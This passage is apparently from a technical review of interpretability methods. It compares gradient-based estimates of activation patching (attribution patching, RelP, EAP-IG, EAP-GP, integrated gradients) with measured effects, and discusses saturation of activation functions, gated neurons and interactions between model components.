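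Qwen2-7B is the exception to RelP's high scores, with a correlation of 0.622, which means a straight line accounts for only 39% of the variance. RelP's correlations for the residual stream (0.549) and attention outputs (0.569) were also lowest on this model, although it still beat attribution patching on both. Qwen2-7B is by far the largest model in the test. One model isn't enough to conclude that RelP gets worse with size, but it is a reason not to assume that the GPT-2 results carry over to larger models.

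RelP's improvement over attribution patching is also mostly limited to MLP outputs and the residual stream. For attention outputs, attribution patching had a correlation above 0.87 in six of the eight models. In GPT-2 Small, its correlation was slightly higher than RelP's (0.979 against 0.962).

The table covers only one task, with prompts of nearly the same form, and each score is for a whole layer's output. Errors for individual neurons could cancel within such a score, so a high correlation across layers doesn't mean that the neurons' scores are right. A layer's output also comes after its own activation functions, so the experiment tests how well each linear map describes the response of later layers, not whether it correctly divides a layer's output among that layer's inputs.

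Correlations also don't measure errors of scale, as method C showed, so they can't be used to detect the half rule's tendency to underestimate small changes. RelP's estimates for Qwen2 and Gemma 2, which have gated MLPs, could therefore correlate well with the measured effects and still be too small.

### The first MLP layer

Nanda found good estimates for every MLP layer of GPT-2 Small except the first, yet attribution patching's correlation in the table is only 0.195 for the same model and task. Both results can be right if the first layer has by far the largest effect, as with method B. There is some evidence that it does. When Wang and colleagues knocked out GPT-2 Small's MLP layers one at a time on this task, only the first made much difference. In the comparison by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, RelP's estimates for this model also improve most visibly on attribution patching's at the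 first MLP layer.

The increase in correlation from 0.195 to 0.992 may therefore come largely from correcting a single layer. That would still be an improvement, because getting the most important layer wrong is a serious error. But the published correlations all include the first layer, so they don't measure how much RelP helps with the others alone.

Nanda explains the first layer's behaviour by noting that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. A token's embedding therefore points in the direction that predicts the same token again, which is rarely the right prediction. The first MLP layer seems to break this symmetry by writing a new vector for the token, which later layers use instead of the embedding. Patching this layer's output at the second mention of a name is then close to replacing "John" with "Mary" in the text. The outliers that Syed and colleagues found fit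 this explanation because they also involved replacing information that came directly from the embeddings.

One possible reason that freezing the model's nonlinearities helps with such a replacement is that "John" disappears from the stream and the later neurons that were responding to it switch off. When a neuron's pre-activation falls to zero, the frozen gate gives the right slope, while the tangent usually overshoots. Other neurons would switch on in response to "Mary", and both methods would largely miss them if they were on the flat part of GELU in the base run. This is only a guess, but comparing the predicted and actual changes of the later neurons could test it.

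Shared embeddings can't fully explain the low correlations, however. The Pythia models use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, but attribution patching had correlations of only about 0.5 for their MLP outputs. Gemma 2 uses one matrix for both, as GPT-2 does, and had the highest correlation of the eight models, 0.910.

### Which frozen part does the work

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze both the normalization divisors and the gates of the activation functions, and used the ordinary gradient through attention. The GPT-2 and Pythia models have no gated MLPs, so their improvement must come from freezing the divisors, freezing the activation functions' gates, or both.

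To test whether normalization causes attribution patching's errors, Baroni and colleagues replaced each LayerNorm in GPT-2 Small with a version that divides by a fixed number, fine-tuning the model as they went. They fine-tuned a second copy in the same way but left LayerNorm in place. In their indirect-object test on the residual stream, they added up attribution patching's absolute errors over all token positions for each layer, then subtracted the total without LayerNorm from the total with it. A positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm made the estimates more accurate. The difference averaged −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so there was no improvement.

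Their experiment replaced the whole stream, while RelP's most striking results are for the outputs of single MLP layers. If anything, this should have made the effect of normalization easier to see, because replacing the whole stream usually changes its direction much more than replacing one layer's output does. RelP also improved the estimates for GPT-2 Small's residual stream, raising the correlation from 0.753 to 0.968. So for the same model, task and kind of patch, removing normalization didn't help but freezing it together with the GELU gates did, which suggests that most of the improvement comes from freezing the gates.

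This evidence is indirect, though, because removing LayerNorm changes the model and therefore the effects that the estimates should match. Freezing leaves the model unchanged and alters only the slope used for the estimate. The other layers may also have become more nonlinear during fine-tuning to compensate for the missing LayerNorm. The two studies also used different statistics, and a method can improve a correlation without reducing the total error. A direct test would freeze only the divisors, then only the gates, and compare both sets of estimates with the same measured effects.

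There is some further evidence from a method called GIM, described in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025). GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It freezes the normalization divisors.
- It recomputes the attention softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the attention weights more evenly, before taking the gradient.
- It divides the gradient at each product by the number of factors.

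GIM doesn't freeze the gates of activation functions. Zhang and Wang compared its scores with measured effects on 13 combinations of model and task, and it was significantly less accurate than attribution patching on 12 of them. For GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, the average error for the five most important components was 55% of the range of measured effects with GIM, compared with 18% with attribution patching.

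Freezing the divisors therefore doesn't guarantee accurate estimates. But this result doesn't show that freezing them makes the estimates worse, because GIM's other changes could be responsible for the errors. Dividing the gradient at products underestimates the response to a small change, as the half rule does, and Zhang and Wang measured absolute errors, which penalise this. They point out that GIM has a different purpose, finding the important connections in a circuit. They didn't test RelP, so it is unclear how it would do on the same measure.

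### Single neurons

In recent tests on single neurons, the estimates were close to the measured effects. Zhang and colleagues individually patched all 14,336 neurons in each of three MLP layers of Gemma-2-9B and compared the effects with the plain gradient estimates. The relative error was 1.5% on the indirect-object task, 1.8% on factual completion and 1.4% on subject-verb agreement.

For Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on the same three tasks, the relative error of the plain estimates was at most 2% in four of the six cases. In the other two, replacing the 16 largest estimates in each layer with exact measurements reduced the error to at most 2%.

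This accuracy fits Nanda's argument that patching a single neuron is a small change. Replacing a whole layer's output is a much larger change because it alters thousands of neurons together. Because the neurons' effects interact, even perfect estimates for all 14,336 neurons could add up to the wrong total for the layer.

The overall error can also be small even when a few components have large errors. In an example from GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error. For someone studying those four components, the average would understate the error.

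Reported errors for a single model can differ widely. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and Wang found an average error of 61% for the five most important components, while Zhang and colleagues found 1.8% for neurons. The 61% figure comes from attention heads, which make larger writes, and from source prompts in which a random token replaced one of the original tokens. It also covers only the most important components and is divided by the range of effects, while the 1.8% figure covers every neuron and is divided by the sum of their effects. An error figure for attribution patching therefore means little without the component, the prompt pair and the statistic.

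### A robot model where the estimates fail

In the most recent comparison, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that produce robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions by, for example, replacing a word with a synonym, reversing a direction or deleting the text. The run with the altered instruction was the base run, and the run with the original instruction supplied the new activations.

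They patched the attention block's output in each layer they tested within the part of the model that generates movements. The metric was the squared error between the predicted movement and a recorded demonstration. These are the correlations between the estimates and the measured effects.

| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

Neither correlation for π0.5 is statistically significant. A Pearson correlation of 0.089 with the reported p-value of 0.49 implies about 60 data points, which would put the true correlation between about −0.16 and 0.33. A weak relationship is therefore possible, but not one nearly as strong as that for GR00T N1.7.

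The estimates were least accurate for reversed directions, such as "left" changed to "right". At four layers of π0.5, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, which would mean that restoring the original activation slightly increased the movement error. It actually reduced the error by 0.05 to 0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the Spearman correlation to 0.251, which was still not significant, and barely changed the Pearson correlation.

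Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the linear approximation gets worse further from the output, as nonlinear steps accumulate, and that reversed directions may push some part of the model past a threshold. Their squared-error metric may also contribute to the error, because it is a curved function of the model's output, so a gradient estimate would be inexact even if the model were linear. But they used this metric for both models, so it can't by itself explain why the estimates worked for only one of them.

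The patches were to attention outputs, so this isn't a direct test of MLP attributions, although the MLP layers after each patch are among the nonlinear steps that the gradient approximates. Good agreement on one model still doesn't guarantee good agreement on another of the same general kind, since the estimates matched the measured effects on GR00T N1.7 but had the wrong sign at those four layers of π0.5.

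## Saturation: when the local slope misses a large change

An estimate can be close to zero while the measured effect is large, as happened for the reversed directions in π0.5. One possible cause is saturation, where a neuron's input is in a flat part of its activation function. The gradient there is near zero, even if the patch would change the neuron's output a lot.

The word "saturation" comes from older activation functions such as the logistic function, which levels off at both ends. ReLU, GELU and SiLU, which current MLP layers use, have slopes of about 1 for large positive inputs and are flat only on the negative side, so a saturated neuron in these layers is one that is switched off. ReLU's slope is exactly zero for negative inputs. GELU's is −0.012 at −3, and SiLU levels off more slowly, reaching a similar slope only at about −6. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026), a paper on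 editing facts in language models, still explains saturation by describing a "fully activated" neuron as one with almost no gradient, which is true of logistic neurons but not of the neurons in current MLP layers.

### From off to on, and back

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is −1 on one prompt and 2 on the other. Here are the true changes in its activation, with the estimates from the tangent (the gradient) and the frozen gate.

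| Activation function | Move | True change | Tangent | Frozen gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | −1 to 2 | 2.11 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| GELU | 2 to −1 | −2.11 | −3.26 | −2.93 |
| SiLU | −1 to 2 | 2.03 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| SiLU | 2 to −1 | −2.03 | −3.27 | −2.64 |
| ReLU | −1 to 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU | 2 to −1 | −2.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |

When the neuron switches on, both estimates miss most of the change. When it switches off, both overshoot.

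Both errors get worse as the off value moves further below zero. If a GELU neuron goes from −4 to 2, its activation rises by 1.95, but the tangent at −4 predicts a change of −0.003. If it goes from 2 to −4, its activation falls by 1.95, but the tangent at 2 predicts a fall of 6.51. Lowering the off value by another unit adds about 1 to this predicted fall but barely changes the actual one.

When $g$ is far below zero in a gated neuron, the gradients through the gate and up projections are both close to zero, so whatever feeds either projection gets almost no credit.

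A neuron that is off in the base run is therefore a likely false negative, while one that is on and switches off gets too high a score. The choice of base run determines which neurons fall into each group. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses "noising" for patching corrupted activations into a clean run and "denoising" for patching clean activations into a corrupted run. For example, a neuron that fires on plural subjects is on for the clean prompt "The keys to the cabinet" and off for the corrupted prompt "The key to the cabinet". With noising, the neuron starts on and its score is too high. With denoising, it starts off and may not appear in the ranking. A neuron that fires on singular subjects has the opposite problem, so neither direction scores both neurons accurately.

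A researcher who already has both forward runs can compute the gradient in each with one more backward pass. A neuron that scores near zero with one gradient and high with the other is a good candidate for a real patch.

### Which sites are exposed

The errors in the table arise when an estimate passes through an activation function. They affect estimates at the pre-activation and everything upstream of it, including the layer's input, earlier attention heads and earlier MLP layers. Estimates at the neuron activation don't have these errors, at least within the neuron's own layer.

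When Zhang and Wang added a correction for the metric's curvature, it removed 56–67% of the error at pre-activations but only 2–7% at neuron activations. They attribute the difference to the metric being nearly linear in the neuron activations, which come after the activation function. Each percentage is a share of that site's own error, so these figures don't show how large the original errors were.

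In an ordinary MLP, patching at the neuron's activation therefore fixes the problem for that neuron without extra computation. But the change still has to pass through the neurons of every later layer, and some of those may be off. For an attention head in an early layer, no choice of patching site avoids these later neurons.

### Averaging the slope along the way

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by sampling the slope at several points between the two values instead of only at one end. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in 2017 to attribute a network's output to its inputs. For a single neuron, it recovers the secant exactly:

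$$(z'-z)\int_0^1 \phi'\big(z+\alpha(z'-z)\big)\,d\alpha = \phi(z')-\phi(z).$$

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus. In practice, we approximate the integral with a sum over so few points that their placement matters. These are the results for the GELU neuron that moves from −1 to 2.

| Where the slope is taken | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Base point only | −0.25 |
| Average of the two ends | 1.50 |
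| Midpoint only | 2.60 |
| Five evenly spaced points, including −1 but not 2 | 1.75 |
| Five evenly spaced points, including 2 but not −1 | 2.45 |
| Midpoints of five equal intervals | 2.12 |
| True change | 2.11 |

The gradient at the midpoint alone is surprisingly accurate, with an error of 23%. Tanyel and Ayvaz use a gradient taken midway between the base and source states for this reason. The second-order term of the Taylor expansion cancels there, leaving an error that shrinks with the cube of the change. However, this scaling is guaranteed only for small changes, not for a move across the whole bend.

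### Interpolating activations or inputs

In a whole network, "between the two values" can mean several things. The most literal version moves one activation $a$ from its base value to its source value while the base prompt stays the same. At each step, the later layers recompute their outputs and backpropagation gives the gradient at $a$. With enough steps, the result is the measured effect itself:

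$$(a'-a)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial a}\Big|_{a+\alpha(a'-a)}d\alpha = \mathcal{L}(a')-\mathcal{L}(a).$$

But this takes much more compute than patching the component directly, which gives the exact number in one forward pass. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so ten steps use about as much compute as 30 forward passes, and they must be repeated for every component. Zhang and Wang put the total for ten steps on every attention head at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

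Their results on smaller models are also less accurate than the formula suggests. For the five most important heads, ten steps reduced the average error from 18.1% to 3.3% of the range of effects in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, but only from 51.7% to 40.6% in Gemma-2-2B on factual prompts. In Pythia-410M on the indirect-object task, the error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.8% with about 40. More steps should bring the estimate closer to the measured effect, so the remaining error probably has another source, such as a mismatch between what the patch changes and what the gradient describes.

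Interpolation saves compute only if many components share each step. One option is to move all of a layer's activations together. Each layer then needs its own set of steps, so the compute required grows with depth. The scores within a layer add up to the effect of replacing the whole layer, but a single neuron's score may differ from the effect of patching that neuron alone, because the other neurons move too.

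Interpolating the inputs takes less compute. The method blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, runs the model on each blend and collects the gradients at every component, so five blends are enough for the entire model. The blended embeddings generally don't correspond to any text, and the method needs a source prompt that aligns with the base prompt token by token, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out.

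Interpolating inputs also introduces an error. The usual formula averages the gradient over the interpolated inputs and multiplies it by the activation's total change. Arora and colleagues call this a misspecified path integral, because the activation may change by different amounts at different steps. Conductance, an older method, multiplies each step's gradient by the activation's change at that step.

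For example, suppose the blending moves a ReLU neuron's pre-activation evenly from −1 to 2, and the metric is $a^2/2$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation. The activation stays at 0 for the first third of the path and then rises to 2, so the metric rises from 0 to 2. The metric's gradient with respect to $a$ is $a$, which averages 0.67 over the path. Multiplying this average by the activation's total change of 2 gives 1.33, but conductance gives the correct value of 2. The two methods would agree if the activation changed at an even rate.

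### EAP-IG

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) applies input interpolation to edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores connections between components. The resulting method, EAP-IG, uses five steps, so it takes about five times as much compute as EAP. Most of its gradients come from blended inputs, so it also works with the KL divergence, whose gradient is zero in the unpatched run.

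They tested the method on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections between heads, MLP layers, inputs and outputs. They built circuits of different sizes from the highest-scoring connections and gave every connection outside the circuit its value from the corrupted prompt. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the model's normal behaviour that remains, where 0 is the metric on the corrupted prompt and 1 is the metric on the clean one.

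EAP-IG's improvement over EAP depended on the task. Faithfulness rose by at least 0.2 at every circuit size when the model had to complete a capital with its country, and by about 0.1 for small circuits when it had to choose a later year to end a span of years. On the indirect-object task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on real patches soon passed 0.8.

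EAP did worst on subject-verb agreement, where its circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections. One cause was that EAP gave a low score to the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, which every faithful circuit needed, while EAP-IG gave it a high score. The linear approximation also did poorly at this layer in Nanda's original comparison, so averaging the gradient may help most where a patch makes a large change early in the model.

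On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the measured effects, higher than EAP's. But its total error was not consistently smaller, and EAP ranked the full set of connections more accurately. EAP-IG generally agreed better with real patches only on the top 50 or fewer connections, which matter most when building a small circuit.

Hanna and colleagues found little benefit from using more than three steps, although integrated gradients normally needs 20 to 300. They suggest that an accurate integral may not matter much for choosing connections, or that their paired prompts are close enough that a few steps suffice. They also tried averaging the gradients from just the two original prompts, which did about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from not depending on a single base run.

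EAP-IG's advantage doesn't hold for every larger model. It did better than EAP on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B wherever there was a visible difference, but not on Llama 3.1. Arora and colleagues report MIB benchmark results for Llama 3.1, scored by the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better. Over five tasks, EAP scored 0.08, interpolating inputs scored 0.10, and interpolating activations scored 0.16. RelP, which needs only one backward pass, also scored 0.08. These scores are for circuits of heads and whole MLP layers, so they don't show which method best estimates the effect of a single neuron.

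### Choosing a different path

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that EAP-IG still suffers from saturation because its path is a straight line that does not depend on the model. They plotted the gradient for one connection in the indirect-object task and found it close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method, EAP-GP, chooses each step by gradient descent, moving the activation in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards its output with the source activation.

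They compared the methods on GPT-2 small with circuits that kept 2.5% of the connections.

| Method | Faithfulness, indirect object | Time | Faithfulness, later year | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

On the indirect-object task, EAP-GP's gain is large and brings the circuit to roughly the level that Hanna and colleagues reached with real patches. EAP-GP takes about 18 times as long as EAP. On the later-year task, EAP was already nearly perfect, which left little room for improvement.

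The explanation is less convincing than the result. The metric really doesn't change on a flat stretch, so including one doesn't make a path integral wrong. Part of the path is flat for the GELU neuron that starts at −1, and the average over five midpoints is still almost exact. Flat stretches do waste steps when there are only five. EAP-GP also multiplies an average gradient by the total change, even though its path may curve, so its scores aren't guaranteed to add up to the real change in the metric. More steps sometimes made its circuits worse, which shouldn't happen if the only problem were that an integral was approximated too coarsely.

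### Unstable scores

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) shows that the choice of approximation can matter more than these faithfulness scores suggest. The paper first measures the effects of GPT-2 small's connections exactly, one prompt pair at a time. A connection's effect varied between pairs with a standard deviation of about half its mean. EAP's estimates varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean, and were generally smaller than the effects they approximated.

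Saturation could produce both patterns. If a later neuron is off in the base run for some prompts and on for others, a connection through it will score near zero on the first group and too high on the second. But the experiment doesn't isolate this cause, and other nonlinearities could also contribute.

Méloux and colleagues then ran EAP-IG on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. Averaged over three models and three tasks, a pair of the resulting circuits shared only 56% of the connections that appeared in either. The variants also produced different circuits. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the later-year task, they computed a median circuit from seven configurations and compared four approximations with it, keeping the other settings the same.

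| Approximation | Connections | Overlap with median circuit | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 23 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 16 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 17 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Average of the two ends | 16 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The circuit error is the share of examples on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's. It was the same for all four approximations, so testing the finished circuit could not have shown which one best estimated the individual effects.

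### How linear MLP layers are on average

Saturation would matter little if neurons rarely left the straight parts of their activation functions. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) tested how much language models need the nonlinearity by replacing one MLP layer at a time with a linear map that, unlike a gradient or a frozen gate, is the same for every prompt. Balogh fitted the map by regression to the layer's inputs and outputs on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, then measured how much the replacement raised perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse.

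| Model | Cheapest layer to replace | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | +1.6% | +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | +0.4% | +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | +8.6% | +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | +3.1% | +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | +7.4% | +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | +1.9% | +513.2% |

Most middle layers of the GPT-2 models can apparently do without their activation functions with little loss in performance, while the Pythia models depend on them more. The figures for GPT-2 Medium exclude its first layer, which Balogh describes as catastrophic to replace. In Pythia-2.8B, the first layer is also the one that is harmful to replace.

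In GPT-2 Medium, replacing any one of layers 4 to 15 raised perplexity by around 2%, but replacing all twelve together raised it by 246% before any further training, far more than the sum of the individual increases.

Balogh's explanation is that GELU is close to the identity above 1 and close to zero below −3, and that the remaining curvature averages out over thousands of neurons. But the slope is about 1 in the first range and about 0 in the second, so a gradient taken in one range doesn't predict the effect of moving to the other. At −4, for example, GELU is almost perfectly linear for small changes, but the gradient there misses nearly all of the effect of a move to 2. The error therefore depends on how often a patch moves a neuron across the bend between the two ranges, which the perplexity figures don't measure. The two ranges also may not contain most neurons. If pre-activations followed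 a standard normal distribution, 84% of them would fall between −3 and 1, outside both ranges.

The average also hides a long tail. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase in loss on a token was 0.003, equivalent to a 0.3% drop in the probability of the correct token. At the 95th percentile, the increase was 0.45, equivalent to a 36% drop. A researcher studying a particular behaviour may well be looking at tokens in this tail.

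It is hard to know in advance which tokens those are. Balogh found that the need for nonlinearity depended on the context rather than the word. In one set of Wikipedia articles, replacing this layer with the linear map made predictions much worse on average for 221 tokens. Of the 149 that also appeared in other articles, only 47 still had much worse predictions, and 40 had better predictions than with the original layer.

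Even where the fitted map works well, its slope differs from the one attribution patching uses. For a GELU neuron with standard normal pre-activations, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.5. When the pre-activation moves from −1 to 2, this line predicts a rise of 1.5, which is much closer to the true change of 2.11 than the −0.25 predicted by the tangent at −1. The line does better because it was fitted to pre-activations on both sides of the bend, whereas the gradient depends only on the pre-activation where it is computed.

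A patch's effect also depends on the difference between two outputs, which can be much smaller than either output. Suppose a layer writes 10.5 in some direction on one prompt and 9.5 on the other, and the fitted map gives 10 for both. The map is within about 5% of the correct output on both prompts and would barely affect perplexity, but it predicts that swapping one output for the other has no effect.

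## Interactions: products, redundancy and cancellation

Saturation makes a linear estimate wrong about one large change. An estimate can also get every single change right and still be wrong about several changes made together, because their effects may not add up. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave out. Let $F(s,t)$ be the metric, where $s$ and $t$ are 1 if the corresponding change is present and 0 if it is absent. Subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect gives

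$$\text{interaction} = F(1,1)-F(1,0)-F(0,1)+F(0,0).$$

This is always zero for a linear function, so no linear map of an MLP can represent an interaction.

### Three small cases

When its inputs are 0 or 1, a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$ acts as a logical AND. For the same inputs, the expression $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x-y)$ acts as an OR. The third case is a gated neuron with output $gu$, where the activation function is again the identity.

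The table gives the true effects of changing each input alone and both together, then the total change that each linear map predicts when both inputs change.

| Case | First input alone | Second input alone | Both | Interaction | Gradient | Frozen gate | Half rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no product |
| AND, 1 to 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | no product |
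| OR, 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | no product |
| OR, 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 | no product |
| Product, 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Product, 2 to 1 | −2 | −2 | −3 | 1 | −4 | −2 | −2 |

In all six rows, the gradient exactly predicts the effect of each input alone, and the sum of these predictions differs from the joint effect by exactly the interaction. Adding up single effects measured by patching would therefore give the same wrong totals.

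The starting point determines what kind of error this causes. When both inputs of the AND start at 0, neither has any effect alone, so a ranking by single effects would discard both. When they start at 1, each gets credit for the whole output. The OR has the opposite pattern. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, the paper that introduced GIM, illustrates the OR with two soldiers in a firing squad. Stopping only one of them doesn't save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither is responsible.

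*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why many published circuits are incomplete. Standard methods often find only some of the inputs to an OR, and can find different ones on different runs. According to *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the remedy is to combine patches in both directions, clean into corrupted and corrupted into clean. In the table, this would reveal the inputs to both the AND and the OR, because each input has a nonzero single effect from one of the two starting points.

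Integrated gradients gets the joint effect right if both inputs move together along the path. For the AND, it gives each input 0.5, which adds up to 1, although neither input changes the output when the other is 0.

### What each method drops from a product

The change in a product has three terms:

$$\Delta(gu) = u\,\Delta g + g\,\Delta u + \Delta g\,\Delta u.$$

When both factors go from 1 to 2, each term is 1 and the total is 3. The methods keep different parts of this sum:

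- The gradient keeps $u\,\Delta g$ and $g\,\Delta u$ but drops $\Delta g\,\Delta u$, so it gives 2.
- Freezing the gate branch keeps only $g\,\Delta u$, which is 1.
- The half rule keeps half of $u\,\Delta g$ and half of $g\,\Delta u$, which also gives 1.

(In a real SwiGLU neuron, $\phi(g)$ takes the place of $g$, and each method must also approximate how $\phi(g)$ changes.)

The half rule is exact when both factors fall to zero together. The GIM paper, *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, calls halving an oversimplification for individual components, which may contribute unequally to the two factors. If a component supplies a share $p$ of $g$ and a share $q$ of $u$, removing it lowers the product by $(p+q-pq)\,gu$. The gradient predicts $(p+q)\,gu$, and the half rule predicts half of that. The following values are for $gu = 1$.

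| Share of $g$ | Share of $u$ | True fall | Gradient | Half rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.098 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The half rule gives the correct effect of removing everything that feeds the neuron. Most heads and neurons, however, probably supply only a small part of each factor. For these components, the plain gradient is nearly exact, and the half rule underestimates the effect by almost a factor of two.

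Halving helped in the paper's own tests, which scored the tokens of a prompt. One measure was comprehensiveness, which is how much less confident the model becomes when the highest-scoring tokens are removed. For Gemma-2 2B on yes-or-no questions, GIM's comprehensiveness was 0.59 with halving and 0.09 without it. But a token's embedding is the entire residual stream at its position before the first layer, so these tests favour a rule suited to removing everything at once. GIM also halves two products inside attention, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the MLPs.

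### Who opened the gate

The main objection to freezing a gate is that it gives no credit to whatever opened the gate. Suppose one attention head detects that a text is in French and raises $g$, while another head supplies $u$ with the meaning of the next word, and the neuron then helps to write the French word. Without the first head, the gate would be closed and the neuron would write nothing, yet holding $\phi(g)$ constant gives all the credit to the second head.

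*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves this in a few lines. If the gate is held constant during the backward pass, its gradient is zero, so its activation times its gradient is also zero, and the other factor receives all the relevance. A zero score for the French-detecting head would therefore result from the method alone and tell us nothing about what the head does. Golden's detached Jacobians treat SwiGLU layers this way.

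The objection is weaker for an ordinary MLP, where the same pre-activation $z$ sets the gate and passes through it, so a component that opens the gate by raising $z$ still gets credit for its contribution to $z$.

An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and uses gates to control what it stores. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) argue that the signal should get all the relevance because gates are meant to control the flow of information, not to be information themselves. They also give an example where this rule fails.

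The rule that gives gates no relevance failed in a simple game where an agent moves along a line and collects a moneybag and some coins. Only coins collected after the moneybag count towards the reward. Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the reward, and it learned to store whether the agent had the moneybag and use that memory to open the gate of a coin counter. The rule gave the coins relevance but gave the moneybag a score of zero. When they split the relevance equally between gate and signal, as the half rule does, the moneybag also received a share.

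One reply to the objection is that equal splitting always gives the gate some of the relevance. But equal splitting did badly on the other tasks in the same paper. Arras and colleagues trained 50 tiny LSTMs to add two numbers from a longer sequence. When all the relevance went to the signal, the correlation between each number and its score was above 0.999. With equal splitting, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.51, and only 54% of the relevance went to the two numbers. On movie reviews, removing the words that equal splitting ranked highest affected the LSTM's accuracy about as much as removing random words.

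A likely explanation for the result on the addition task is that the signal carries the number's value, while the gate only controls whether it is stored. The half rule then sends half of the relevance to the gate, and this half ends up at steps that have little to do with the sum. These results may not apply to gated MLPs, because an LSTM's gate stays between 0 and 1, while both factors of a SwiGLU neuron can grow large. In the Mamba experiments described earlier, the half rule did better than holding the gate branch constant.

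A more direct test uses a single SwiGLU neuron in which $u$ stays at 1 while another component moves $g$, in either direction, between −3, where the gate is nearly closed, and 3, where it is open.

| Move of $g$ | True change | Gradient | Gate branch held constant | Half rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 to 3 (opening) | 3.00 | −0.53 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 3 to −3 (closing) | −3.00 | −6.53 | 0 | −2.86 |

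When the gate starts open, the half rule gives the component a good score, but partly by luck. The frozen slope predicts a fall of 5.72, nearly twice the true fall, and halving it happens to correct most of the error. The reply is still only partly right, because when the gate starts closed there is almost no credit to split, and the half rule predicts less than 5% of the true change.

This affects *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which applies RelP with the half rule but takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt. If a neuron's gate opens only on the clean prompt, a component that opens it will get almost no credit through that neuron. Patching $g$ alone, or taking a second gradient on the clean prompt, would reveal the missing contribution.

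### Why single effects don't determine a joint effect

Researchers usually score components one at a time but then remove or keep them in groups. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove a formula for what this leaves out. For a set $C$ of components,

$$\text{joint effect}(C) = \sum_{i\in C}\text{effect}(i) + \sum_{T\subseteq C,\ |T|\ge 2}\text{interaction}(T).$$

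Each group of two or more components has its own interaction. For ten components, exact patching gives ten single effects, but the joint effect also depends on 1,013 interactions, which cannot be computed from the single effects, however accurate those are.

One experiment measured interactions between attention heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task by replacing the heads' outputs with their values on prompts that use three unrelated names. Patching the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but patching all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads support the right answer when the circuit is intact, since patching them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit was already patched, they favored the wrong name, and patching them too raised the logit difference by 1.08. The interaction between the two groups, measured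 as a drop in the logit difference, is therefore −2.52.

A single component can also interact with everything else that differs between the two prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues give the example of a head that copies the correct name to the output. Putting its clean output into the corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.58, but putting its corrupted output into the clean run lowered it by only 0.29. Both effects were measured exactly, so the difference of −2.28 is the interaction between the head and the rest of the model, not an error in either measurement. On the clean prompt, the rest of the model can supply the name without the head.

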